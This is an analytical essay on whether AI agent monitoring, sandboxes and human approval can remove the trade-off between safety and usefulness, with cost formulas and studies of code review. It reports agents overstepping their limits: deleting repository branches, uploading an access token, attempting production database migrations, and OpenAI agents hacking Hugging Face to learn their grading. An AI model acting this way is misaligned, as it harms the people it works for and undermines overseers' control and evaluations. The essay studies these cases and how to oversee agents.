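# Powerful AI and Safe AI: Whether Better Monitoring Can Remove the Trade-off

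## The two positions and what they disagree about

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a file system or a payment service. Companies now use agents to write software, run parts of their business and handle routine office work. The less a company has to supervise an agent, the more work the agent can do for it, but the more damage the agent can do before anyone notices. Researchers, lawyers and companies disagree about whether this trade-off can be removed. Some hold that every control that makes an agent safer also makes it less useful. Others hold that monitoring fast enough to keep up with an agent lets a company trust it with more work, so safety makes the agent more useful.

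*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes an agent that changes a company's live software, the version its customers are using. The agent reads the code, proposes changes, runs tests and, with safeguards in place, triggers a deployment, which releases the new version to customers. Its actions, meaning the steps that touch something outside the model, differ in how much they can break. Running a test rarely hurts anyone, while a bad deployment can take the whole service down. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the company's own programming agent, lists mishaps from an internal log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third attempted migrations against a production database.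 Anthropic attributes all of these to overeagerness, with the agent trying to help but going further than the user intended.

The company could have a person approve each step. Before each action, the agent would send an approval prompt and wait for permission. These prompts protect users as long as users read them, but people who see a great many stop reading closely.

The company could instead run its agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits which files, networks and services they can reach. Anthropic rates its own sandbox as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. The difficulty is worse than usual for a company whose agents have to change live software, because that software is outside the sandbox.

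Another option is to have a monitor watch the agent. A monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that reads what an agent does and judges whether it is acceptable. Some monitors check an action before it runs and can stop it, while others review the record afterwards. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a second model judges the riskier actions before they run, allows most of them and blocks the rest. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way to do the task.

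Approvals add waiting time, sandboxes take engineering hours and rule out some tasks, and monitors use computing power and occasionally block good changes. These drawbacks are usually called the safety tax, meaning the extra resources a safe system needs, or the performance it loses, compared with an unsafe one. The two positions disagree about whether monitoring can eliminate this tax, or even turn it into a gain.

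### The case that the trade-off stays

On this view, most safety measures work like a dial with "safer but less capable" at one end and "less safe but more capable" at the other. Testing before release takes staff and computing power away from building the next system. A person in the loop slows the agent down and keeps it from carrying out plans that the person cannot understand. Access to money, the open internet and extra computers makes an agent more capable, but also makes its failures harder to contain. A company can choose where to set each dial, but it cannot buy a system that avoids these trade-offs. The comparison comes from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who argued in 2021 that such dials are inevitable. His argument is on the reading list of the *Alignment Tax* reference page on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place. Byrnes was writing about artificial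 general intelligence, a hypothetical system able to do most intellectual work, rather than a programming agent of 2026, but the dials he describes are recognisable in the company's choice.

People who see a trade-off between power and safety in AI don't welcome it, and their position is not an argument against safety. It implies that one should ask how much power is lost for a given gain in safety and try to reduce that loss, instead of rejecting every safety proposal that makes AI less powerful.

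Lawyers have reached a related conclusion by considering why customers buy agents. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) examine how the European Union's AI Act copes with systems that act largely on their own. They take meaningful oversight to mean that people can monitor an agent in real time and override it, and they doubt that people can do this when agents work at superhuman speed and in large numbers. They add that even oversight that works can impose significant costs and undermine the core of what an agent offers, its ability to operate autonomously. They make this point in one sentence of a long article and give no measurements. The reasoning is still hard to fault as far as it goes, because customers who pay for work that needs no watching lose part of what they bought if they have to watch it. But it applies mostly to monitoring by people. A software monitor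 leaves the customer free to do something else, and the opposing camp starts its argument from this point.

Competition makes the trade-off harsher. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, with several others, warned in 2024 that as agents become faster and cheaper than human workers, organisations might have to cut back on expensive human checks or lose to rivals that do. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* quotes the warning and disputes it. If Bengio and Hinton are right, a company that is willing to pay the safety tax may be unable to keep paying it and stay competitive.

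### The case that monitoring removes it

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, states the opposite view most plainly, and it has a product to sell. In *Apollo x Tailscale* (February 2026), it announced Watcher, a monitor for AI agents. Apollo grants that the trade-off exists. A firm that goes from one experimental agent to hundreds can no longer read everything its agents do, so it has to choose between productivity and safety. Apollo says it is building Watcher "to resolve this trade-off". The software reads the agents' activity and flags more than twenty kinds of failure, which is meant to let one engineer keep several agents under control. The announcement is marketing and reports no measurements. It also lists blocking harmful actions before they execute as a future feature, so the product as described in February directed human attention better but still depended on it.

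Tallam, who writes from the enterprise AI vendor Kamiwaza, goes further and denies that safety and usefulness are opposed at all "along the operationally relevant range". The argument depends on what counts as usefulness. A bank gets no value from a highly capable agent that it is afraid to connect to its payment system. If controls on the agent's actions persuade the bank to connect it, the controls have created the value, so an unrestrained agent in a laboratory is the wrong comparison. Tallam concedes that a policy which refers too many decisions to people will make an agent less useful, so some trade-off remains at the margin. The evidence is thin so far, because Tallam has measured only the core of a policy engine and leaves the test of a full system with a live agent to others.

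Understanding AI, a newsletter, reaches the same optimism without relying on monitors. It argues that organisations can have "the best of both worlds" if they manage agents roughly as they manage employees. Its writer tried Claude Code, tired of the approval prompts and began to let common commands through, which is the dilemma that Bengio and Hinton describe. The newsletter's solution is to give each copy of an agent a sandbox that holds only what its task requires, let it work unwatched, and inspect the finished product. Software companies already have the tools for this: version histories that let them undo a change, automated tests, review by an experienced developer, and releases that go to one percent of users first. The newsletter expects a video game startup to skip steps that a hospital system will insist on, since review takes up programmers' time and mistakes cost the two very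 different amounts. It therefore denies that the choice is stark, but not that a trade-off exists.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, fall between the two positions, although the camps they set out to reconcile are cybersecurity practitioners and AI safety researchers. Their main example is an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. They agree with the security practitioners that known methods of control would have prevented the incident, but not that the problem is therefore solved. Because agents keep improving, Kapoor and Narayanan think control will keep pace only with enough investment in new research, in turning existing research into usable tools, and in changing organisations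 so that people adopt those tools. They are "cautiously optimistic" if that investment is made.

Kapoor and Narayanan are less confident than they were in their earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which argued that people could remain in control of AI without drastic policy interventions. They now write that they trusted companies too readily to take basic precautions. This matters for the dispute over monitoring because even a cheap and effective control can't remove the trade-off at a company that doesn't use it.

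### How "alignment tax" acquired its meaning

The idea of a tax on safety is older than the AI agents people now apply it to. Yudkowsky's *aligning adds time* (2017) compared two imaginary projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One builds an advanced AI that is aligned, meaning that it pursues what its makers intend, and takes enough care to have a better than 25 percent chance of success. The other cuts every corner. Yudkowsky proposed that the careful project would normally need at least 50 percent more time or two more years, whichever is less. He argued mostly from engineering in general, using examples such as space probes that nobody can repair after launch and hospital equipment that must not kill the patient. These examples make a delay plausible but don't show how long it would be.

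In this early version, Yudkowsky's list of the extra work that safety required included building new parts for transparency and monitoring, among them a separate AI to inspect the first one. He also expected that if people had to check every major event, their speed would limit the whole system's. The present claim that a monitor can remove the trade-off therefore reverses his view of monitoring as added work, and it depends on the monitor adding less work and delay than the human checks it replaces.

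Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, popularized the idea. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *alignment tax* cites a 2020 talk of his and describes two responses: get the relevant groups to accept the tax, or reduce it by making AI methods easier to align. LessWrong defines the term broadly to include developers' time and computing power as well as lost performance. In the extreme cases it describes, having no tax removes any reason to deploy an unaligned system, while the maximum tax makes an aligned system worthless, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and none.

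Technical papers have since given the term narrower, measurable definitions. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on a set of general tests before safety training, minus its score on the same tests afterwards. A model that scores 80 before and 77 after has a tax of 3 points, and one that scores higher afterwards has a negative tax. One can also state the tax as extra computing power. If the safer model needs two attempts at every task to match the other model's single attempt, the tax is 100 percent.

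*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses the term "safety tax" for both the capability a model loses when a safety method is applied and the difficulty of putting that method into practice. The paper says both matter because developers are more likely to adopt safety techniques that are easy to implement and reduce capability only slightly.

The narrow definition is exact, but it leaves out nearly everything that worries the company with the live software. A test score does not measure the time engineers spend waiting on approval prompts, the price of running a monitor, or the tasks that no one dares to give the agent. A researcher can therefore be right to report a tax of zero for the same model that a manager rightly says carries a heavy one.

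### Three claims inside one word

People who argue about "the trade-off" are often addressing different questions: whether it is logically necessary, whether it exists with today's methods, and whether it will exist for more capable AI. Each question needs different evidence, and the answers may well differ.

The logical claim is that a constraint cannot raise a maximum. Let A be all the ways in which a company could run its agents, S the ways that a safety rule permits, and V(x) the value of running them in way x. Since S is part of A,

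$$\max_{x \in S} V(x) \le \max_{x \in A} V(x)$$

The inequality holds for any rule. It does not give the size of the gap, which is zero if the best way of running the agents was already safe. It also compares the best that a company could do in principle, whereas Tallam is describing what cautious companies actually agree to do, so someone can accept both the inequality and Tallam's argument.

Whether today's methods force a trade-off between safety and usefulness is an empirical question. The safety-usefulness frontier is the most usefulness that current methods can achieve at each level of safety. A company below the frontier can improve both at once, but a company on it has to give up some of one to gain more of the other until somebody invents a better method. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a gain on both. By Anthropic's own figures, its monitor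 matched or outperformed manual approval on every safety measure the company tested, and business customers who use the mode submit about 25 percent more code changes, though this increase may partly reflect who chooses to use it. The same announcement still advises people to spend time reviewing the agent's actions themselves when the stakes are high and the changes affect production infrastructure.

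Evidence from model training suggests that there is no general rule for how safety affects usefulness. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of language model evaluation, finds that studies of the alignment tax measure different aspects of it under particular conditions. It recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must fall as the other rises.

The claim about the trend is the hardest to test because it concerns systems that do not exist yet. Monitors are AI models too, so they may improve along with agents, and the trade-off could then shrink with each generation. Agents may instead become too capable for their monitors. A reader of Understanding AI objected that a sandbox works only while the agent cannot break out of it, and that human approval works only while the agent cannot talk people into approving its plans. The newsletter's argument relies on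 its author's doubt that superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, is coming at all. If it never comes, ordinary management methods may work for a long time. Otherwise, monitoring could make agents both safer and more useful for some years, until a new generation forces companies to choose between safety and usefulness again.

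## When a safety constraint lowers value and when it raises it

A safety constraint cannot raise the maximum value a company can get from an agent, because the best safe way of running the agent is also available without the constraint. Suppose a company earns $60 a task when its agent changes live software unmonitored and $45 with the best safe method. A rule requiring safety then costs the company $15 a task. If the figures were reversed, the rule would cost nothing, because the safe method would already be the more profitable one.

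The proof assumes a fixed list of options. A rule removes options from that list, but inventing a monitor adds one, which can raise the maximum value and cannot lower it. The subset argument therefore applies to a requirement to use a monitor, but not to whether the monitor was worth inventing.

The proof also assumes that removing some options doesn't change the value of the others, which is false when other people respond to the constraint. For example, a bank may pay more for an agent if the supplier cannot switch off its monitor than for the same agent if the supplier only promises to leave the monitor on. The supplier then gains by giving up the option to switch it off.

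### The four dials

Testing involves the mildest trade-off of Byrnes's three dials (testing, human involvement and access to resources). Some tests make a system both safer and better because developers learn from them how it behaves, so a company that cared only about performance would run them too. The trade-off begins only with further tests that don't improve performance.

A fourth dial, for norms, sets how cautiously an AI follows laws and social customs. A very cautious system does less harm but passes up some unusual actions that would have been good and effective. For instance, a programming agent that never edits a colleague's file without permission won't overwrite that colleague's work, but it also won't fix an urgent fault in the file while the colleague is asleep.

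A monitor reduces the need for some safety constraints more than others. It can replace many of the pauses for human review and make giving an agent money or network access less dangerous. It does little to reduce testing before release, and may add to it, because someone has to test the monitor as well.

Byrnes thinks the size of the tax matters because more people comply with a tax of 0.1 percent than with one of 80 percent. A reader objected that letting outsiders check where a company has set a dial may matter more than keeping the tax low, because a government can then enforce the setting. Byrnes agreed that such checks would help, but still expected enforcement to work better when the tax is low.

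A more general version of the argument is that for almost any goal, and almost any agent that achieves it safely, some other agent achieves more of it unsafely. This is a conjecture, since nobody in that exchange defined "goal", "agent" and "safely" precisely enough to prove it. It is plausible because an agent that may ignore safety has more plans to choose from, but how convincing it is depends on what the goal includes. An agent that skips the tests will do better if the goal is to ship as much code as possible, but many reckless agents will do worse than careful ones if the goal is a service that still works next year. The conjecture is most convincing where the damage falls outside the goal, or where it is so rare that the reckless agent usually avoids it. It also matters more for capable systems, because a weak enough agent is safe whatever it tries to do.

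### What an undeployed agent earns

Tallam replies that an agent is worth its output minus the cost of the damage it causes, and is worth nothing to a company that is afraid to use it. Tallam states this formally as Claim 6, which says that controls that rule out the worst failures increase the share of planned uses a company can put into operation, and that usefulness should mean that share. Tallam proposes to measure it by counting how many jobs on a list an agent can do on real systems while the company meets its legal obligations. Tallam expects an agent without controls to score near zero in regulated industries because no regulated company would deploy it.

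The claim depends heavily on that near-zero score, which is an assumption. Kapoor and Narayanan complain that companies neglect basic precautions, which suggests that some would deploy the agent even without the controls. For those companies, the controls make deployment safer but slightly less productive, and the only gain is the harm avoided.

Tallam concedes that over-strict policies can lower value, and gives two ways to measure the loss. One is the share of actions that the controls block although a correct policy would have allowed them. The other is the share that they refer to a person. Tallam wants companies to keep this second share within a target band, since very few referrals can mean that risky actions are going through unseen. At the other extreme, if a customer support agent that can issue refunds has to wait for a supervisor to approve every small credit, customers get the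 slow service that the agent was supposed to replace.

Tallam cites CaMeL as evidence that a safety constraint lowers value only slightly at the margin. CaMeL defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email. It takes the steps of a task only from the user's request, so that text from elsewhere cannot change them, and it restricts where data may go. On AgentDojo, a set of 97 email, banking and travel tasks, an agent completed 77 percent of the tasks with CaMeL and 84 percent without it.

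The seven-point loss amounts to one in twelve of the tasks the undefended agent finishes. The defence is worthwhile if it leads a company to delegate enough extra work to make up for that loss. If every finished task is worth the same, a company that gave an undefended agent 100 tasks would have to give the defended one at least 110 to get more value from it. That is a modest increase, and Tallam predicts that companies will delegate that much more, but offers no count of the deployments that CaMeL made possible. CaMeL also restricts how the agent works rather than monitoring it, so the seven-point figure is weak evidence of how much a monitor would reduce performance.

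In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra as too risky to deploy. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorised scope, and that it released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after scrapping the earlier version. However capable GPT-6.1 was, it earned nothing from the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases" but adds that they give it more confidence to go ahead. The case only partly fits Tallam's argument, because OpenAI's own decision made the model worthless to the company. A less careful company could have released it and collected the revenue, at least until something went wrong.

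### Whether the tax can be negative

Tallam's claim is about what companies deploy. Some alignment researchers make a bolder claim about the models themselves, that a safety technique can make a model more capable and so have a negative alignment tax. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards the answers that people prefer. The method made models less toxic and much better at doing what users asked. The leading developers all adopted it to some degree, probably more because they couldn't compete without it than because they were concerned about catastrophe.

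Critics answer that this argument credits a technique with the effects of one use of it. The people who judge the model's answers can reward helpfulness, harmlessness or both. If developers told them to reward only helpfulness, the model would probably be no less capable, and it would do some things that the safer model refuses. On this view, the safety part of the training does lower the model's value, but the much larger gain from the helpfulness part hides the loss.

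The disagreement is easier to see with an agent that reviews its own plans before acting. Suppose it completes 60 out of 100 tasks without review, 70 when it checks its plans for errors and expense, and 69 when it also considers whether they would hurt anyone. The full check has a tax of minus 9 tasks compared with no review, and a tax of plus 1 compared with checking only for errors and expense. The critics are right that the second comparison isolates the effect of the safety check. This is the subset argument applied to the uses of one technique.

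The researchers who hope for a negative tax can accept this and still have a point. They are looking for techniques in which safety and performance are so hard to separate that even a greedy company takes both. They admit that human feedback is at best a weak example, and they expect some decisions to require a choice between safety and performance whatever the technique. Even such a technique might leave dangerous AI easier to build than safe AI if it makes both easier to build.

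A monitor that stops an agent from deleting the wrong files saves the company money, so even a company with no interest in safety would buy it. The safety checks that lower value are the ones such a company would leave out.

### The net value of a monitored agent

A manager deciding whether to buy a monitor needs numbers as well as arguments. Let G be the gross value of a task, before any costs of monitoring or harm. If an unmonitored agent does harm in a share p of its tasks, and each harmful task costs the company L, the company earns G − pL per task on average.

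A monitor costs c per task to run. In a share f of tasks it stops the agent although nothing was wrong, and each of these false stops costs h in delay and staff time. It also detects a share d of the harmful tasks in time to prevent the loss, so the chance of a loss falls from p to p(1 − d). The net value per task is then

$$N = G - c - fh - p(1-d)L$$

Running the agent with the monitor is better than running it without one if the harm the monitor prevents, pdL, is greater than its cost, c + fh. The company can also choose not to deploy the agent, which earns zero.

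Take a task worth $50, a monitor that costs $2, false stops in 2 percent of tasks at $20 each, and harm in 0.1 percent of tasks. These are illustrative figures, not measurements. The monitor and its false stops cost $2.40 a task between them. If a harmful task costs $100,000, the unmonitored agent causes $100 of expected harm per task and loses the company $50. With a monitor that detects 90 percent of harmful tasks, the expected harm falls to $10 and the company earns $37.60. The outcome changes a great deal with the size of the loss:

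| Loss from one harmful task | Net value, no monitor | Net value, monitor with 90% detection | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $49.00 | $47.50 | Run unmonitored |
| $10,000 | $40.00 | $46.60 | Monitor |
| $100,000 | −$50.00 | $37.60 | Monitor |
| $1 million | −$950.00 | −$52.40 | Do not deploy |
| $10 million | −$9,950.00 | −$952.40 | Do not deploy |

The monitor lowers the agent's value when a harmful task costs less than about $2,700, and raises it when the cost is higher. When the cost is between $50,000 and $476,000, the agent loses money without the monitor and makes money with it. Tallam's claim holds in this range, because the monitor makes the agent worth deploying. Above $476,000, the company should not deploy the agent even with the monitor.

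At $10 million, the expected harm before any detection is $10,000 a task, and the company has only $47.60 a task to offset it. To break even, d has to reach about 99.5 percent. With 99 percent detection, the company still loses $52.40 a task. An error of half a percentage point in the detection rate changes the result by $50, the whole value of the task, so the company has to know how the seller measured that rate.

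Even a monitor that turns a loss into a profit leaves the agent earning less than a harmless agent with the same skills, which would need no monitor and would earn the full $50. In the $100,000 case, the monitored agent earns $12.40 less: $10 for harm that the monitor misses, $2 for running it and 40 cents for false stops. Perfect detection would still leave a gap of $2.40. The monitor therefore creates $37.60 of value compared with leaving the agent unused, while safety costs $12.40 compared with having an agent that never does harm. People can agree on all these numbers and still disagree about the trade-off because they are making different comparisons.

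The formula uses averages, which can mislead a small firm. A loss of $10 million in one task out of 1,000 may bankrupt the firm long before it has run enough tasks for its losses to average out. L must also include losses to outsiders for N to measure the value to society. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that firms will check their agents as little as possible when they don't pay for such losses.

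The formula also treats failures as separate events, although one unnoticed error can lead to the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this for human review. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, r the cost of reviewing one action, k the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β the strength with which unreviewed errors build on each other. The expected cost per action is

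$$T(a) = r(1-a) + ka(1+\beta a)$$

When β is zero, the cheapest policy is to review everything or nothing, depending on whether harm or review costs more. When errors build on each other, reviewing only some actions can be cheapest. With r = $2, k = $1 and β = 1.5, reviewing everything costs $2 per action, reviewing nothing costs $2.50, and reviewing two-thirds of the actions costs $1.83. The model is conceptual and uses no estimates from real companies, but it explains why a firm might sensibly trust an agent with only some of its work.

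*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) gives a similar formula for a whole business process. A gate sends some decisions to a person, who costs more than the agent, and every wrong decision the agent makes alone adds a penalty. Giving the agent more freedom lowers spending on people but raises the expected penalty. In all of these formulas, a control raises value as long as it prevents more harm than it costs and lowers value after that, but none of them proves that monitoring is worth its cost.

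### Moving the frontier or spending more on safety

A company that wants a safer agent can look for a better monitor or use its current one more strictly. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, described this choice in June 2026 in *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. A better technique moves the safety-usefulness frontier outward, so the company gets more safety for the same loss of usefulness. A larger "safety budget" means the company gives up more usefulness for safety while using the techniques it already has.

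In the example above, usefulness is what the agent earns before subtracting any harm, G − c − fh, which comes to $47.60 a task. Suppose a new monitor detects 95 percent of harmful tasks instead of 90, at the same price and with no more false stops. This moves the frontier, because usefulness stays at $47.60 while the risk halves. If the company instead sets its old monitor to stop more tasks, detection also rises to 95 percent, but false stops rise from 2 to 10 percent of tasks. Usefulness then falls to $46.00, so the added safety costs the company $1.60 a task.

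A stricter setting can reduce usefulness and still raise net value, depending on how much a harmful task costs. When a harmful task costs $100,000, the stricter setting raises net value from $37.60 to $41.00, because it prevents another $5 of expected harm. When the loss is $10,000, the same setting lowers net value from $46.60 to $45.50. People who say that monitoring removes the trade-off are claiming that monitors shift the frontier, giving companies more safety for the same usefulness, but a company on the new frontier still has to decide how strict to be.

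Shlegeris thinks the model describes some developers well. One kind takes the risks seriously but believes it can't slow down, perhaps because a less careful rival is a year behind. Another lets worried employees choose its safety measures within a fixed budget. Both will pick the measures that reduce risk most for the money, so they will adopt a monitor that is cheap and effective.

The model does not fit cases where a company adopts safety measures to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The company then chooses the least expensive measures that satisfy them, and may prefer a monitor that produces impressive reports to one that catches more. Shlegeris thinks these cases are plausibly more important than the ones the model fits. If he is right, a better monitor could move the frontier while companies remain well short of it.

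He also argues that progress in capability can lead a developer to spend more on safety. If each further gain in speed is worth less than the last, a developer that is already fast gives up less by slowing down. He expects the effect to be weaker in practice because advances soon spread to rivals.

Dollars are a poor unit for some of the risks Shlegeris considers. He sometimes defines safety as the chance that the developer's own AI causes no catastrophe, and usefulness as the chance that other people cause none. Under these definitions, keeping a powerful AI switched off also carries risk, because the AI might have helped to prevent someone else's catastrophe.

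### Costs inside the model and costs around it

Developers add monitors, sandboxes and approval prompts around a finished model, whereas safety training changes the model itself. This training usually comes after the model has been trained on a broad range of text, and it can damage what the model learned earlier. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* tries to limit that loss. In the formula, safety training lowers the chance of harm, p, and may also lower the gross value, G. A monitor changes neither but adds its own costs.

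Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers a geometric account of the cost inside the model. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and one can think of each list as a point in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to a direction in this space and that each capability does too. Training can move the model's representations only a limited distance, B. If safety and a capability are at right angles, the model can become safer without any change in the capability. If the directions overlap, a move along one is also a move along the other. For a single capability at an angle α to safety, the largest possible safety gain ΔS for a given change in capability ΔC is

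$$\Delta S = \Delta C\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta C^2}$$

Young defines the tax rate τ as the square of the overlap, which for one capability is cos²α. When α is 60 degrees, the rate is 0.25, and a developer who keeps the capability unchanged can still get about 87 percent of the safety that moving the same distance could provide without that constraint.

On this account, part of the overlap comes from the model's limited size. A model has to fit many unrelated features into a limited number of dimensions, so some end up close together, and a larger model has more room to separate them. The rest comes from the tasks themselves, and a larger model would not remove that part of the tax. Persuasive and manipulative writing draw on the same understanding of a reader, and useful knowledge of chemistry includes knowledge of dangerous compounds. Researchers could distinguish the two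 kinds of overlap by measuring the tax on each task in models of increasing size. The tax should shrink where the overlap comes from limited size and level off where it comes from the task.

A high tax rate doesn't by itself show that safety reduces capability, although Young describes it that way. At an angle of zero, the formula reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together, yet the rate is 1 and Young calls the trade-off unavoidable. They trade off one for one only at 180 degrees, when the directions are opposite. The rate is also 1 there, because squaring removes the sign. The rate therefore measures how closely safety and capability are tied, and the sign is needed to tell whether raising one raises or lowers the other. Young's result about negative taxes, in which a gain in capability also brings a gain in safety, depends on that sign.

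The account is theoretical and has no experiments of its own. It covers small changes to a model and average inputs, and it assumes that the developer has found the right safety direction. If that direction is wrong, the constraint can have a low tax and still not provide the intended safety.

When safety training makes a model less capable, a customer who uses it only to run tests loses as much ability as one who lets it change live software. A company can instead leave a monitor off where a mistake would cost $1,000 and turn it on where one would cost $100,000. However, training also works where nobody is watching. OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring while it trains a model, when it is least sure of the model's alignment, and gives alignment more weight as it allows the model wider access.

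A reduction in one kind of cost can also outweigh an increase in the other. Suppose that further safety training halves the chance of harm in the earlier example, to 0.05 percent, but lowers the value of each task by 1 percent. With a $100,000 loss and 90 percent detection, net value rises from $37.60 to $42.10. With a $10 million loss, the detection rate needed to break even falls from about 99.5 to 99.1 percent, so the monitor can miss almost twice as large a share of harmful tasks.

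## How human approval limits the speed of AI work

The company with the live software could have an engineer approve every step the agent takes. This is the oldest way to control automated work and the clearest case of safety limiting the agent's value. Better engineering may make a monitor cheaper to run, but a person reads at about the same speed however fast the agent becomes.

### The bound on the speed-up

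Suppose a job takes one unit of time when people do all of it. A share s of that time has to stay at human speed, and an agent does the rest k times faster. The job now takes s + (1 − s)/k, so the speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{s + \frac{1-s}{k}}$$

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much they gain from extra processors. If a software change used to take ten hours, including one hour for checking and approval, then s is 10 percent. An agent that works 20 times faster cuts the other nine hours to 27 minutes. The change then takes an hour and 27 minutes, about 6.9 times faster than before. Even an infinitely fast agent would leave the hour of checking and approval, so the speed-up can never exceed 10 times.

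| Share of work that stays human | Agent 5 times faster | Agent 20 times faster | Agent 100 times faster | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 4.8 | 16.8 | 50.3 | 100 |

With a slow agent, cutting the human share from 10 percent to 1 percent raises the speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8. With an agent 100 times faster than a person, the same cut raises it from 9.2 to 50.3. The company therefore gains more from removing the approver as agents improve, which is one source of the competitive pressure that Bengio and Hinton warned about.

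The formula assumes that the engineer is always ready to review a change, so it understates the delay from human approval. If each change waits two hours before anyone looks at it, the speed-up falls from 6.9 to 2.9. The company can run several agents at once so that work continues during the wait, but an engineer still has to read every change. An engineer who only approves changes gets through ten in ten hours, the time one person used to need to finish a single change, so the limit of 10 applies to output as well. The limit is lower if people need longer to understand a change that they did not write.

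### The bottleneck in software companies

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that ran into this limit. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before it is added to the shared code. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In April 2026, the average active developer wrote 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

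AI accounts for only part of that increase. The main estimate from He and colleagues is 1.46 times, based on comparing each developer's output before and after adopting the tools and allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The company also set no limit on spending for AI tools, so most companies would probably gain less.

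Its human reviewers could not keep up. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of human reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. AI reviewers took over much of the work, and the share they reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Even so, pull requests the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

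The company thus kept up its pace partly by letting work bypass human reviewers, which lowers s in the formula. Coarse measures of quality did not get worse. Developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes over the next two weeks. This is some evidence that the lost reviews had not been preventing much. But safety checks exist mainly to prevent rare and serious accidents, and He and colleagues warn that their measures miss incidents.

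Human review has declined elsewhere too, though the records are harder to interpret. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review on 61 percent of some 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories, though someone may have read those changes without leaving a comment.

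Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined whether the extra code led to more software reaching users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and manage code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Their commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180 percent, the number of projects they worked on by 50 percent, and their releases by only 30 percent.

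Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. How much of a gain passes through depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Let θ be the percentage by which a stage's output rises when its input from the previous stage rises by 1 percent. If σ is below 1 and human effort at the stage stays fixed, even an unlimited supply of code multiplies the stage's output by at most

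$$(1-\theta)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Their data fit a σ of 0.25, which means that code is a poor substitute for the human work that follows. With that σ and a θ of 0.5, unlimited code would raise output by only 26 percent. This limit is much lower than the tenfold one above because people in this model don't use the time they save on writing code to review it. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that developers would shift some of that time in practice.

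Both studies find a bottleneck after the AI has done its work, but safety review is only part of it. People who review code also look for ordinary bugs and learn how the system works, and a release requires design decisions and coordination between teams. Customers may also be part of the bottleneck. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. A company that dropped every safety check would still have to wait for the other review and release work, so the figures overstate how much better monitoring alone could speed up work.

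### How approval wears out

The limit on speed would be easier to accept if human approvers always checked the work carefully. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people check less carefully the longer they do the job, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper applies decades of research on automation to AI agents and reports no experiment of its own.

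Part of the decline happens within a single session. People pay less attention when they have to answer too many prompts, a problem known as approval fatigue. They are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Routine decisions encourage quick, habitual thinking, and people do not easily switch to slower, more critical thinking in the middle of a task. They may therefore miss a dangerous command that follows dozens of harmless ones.

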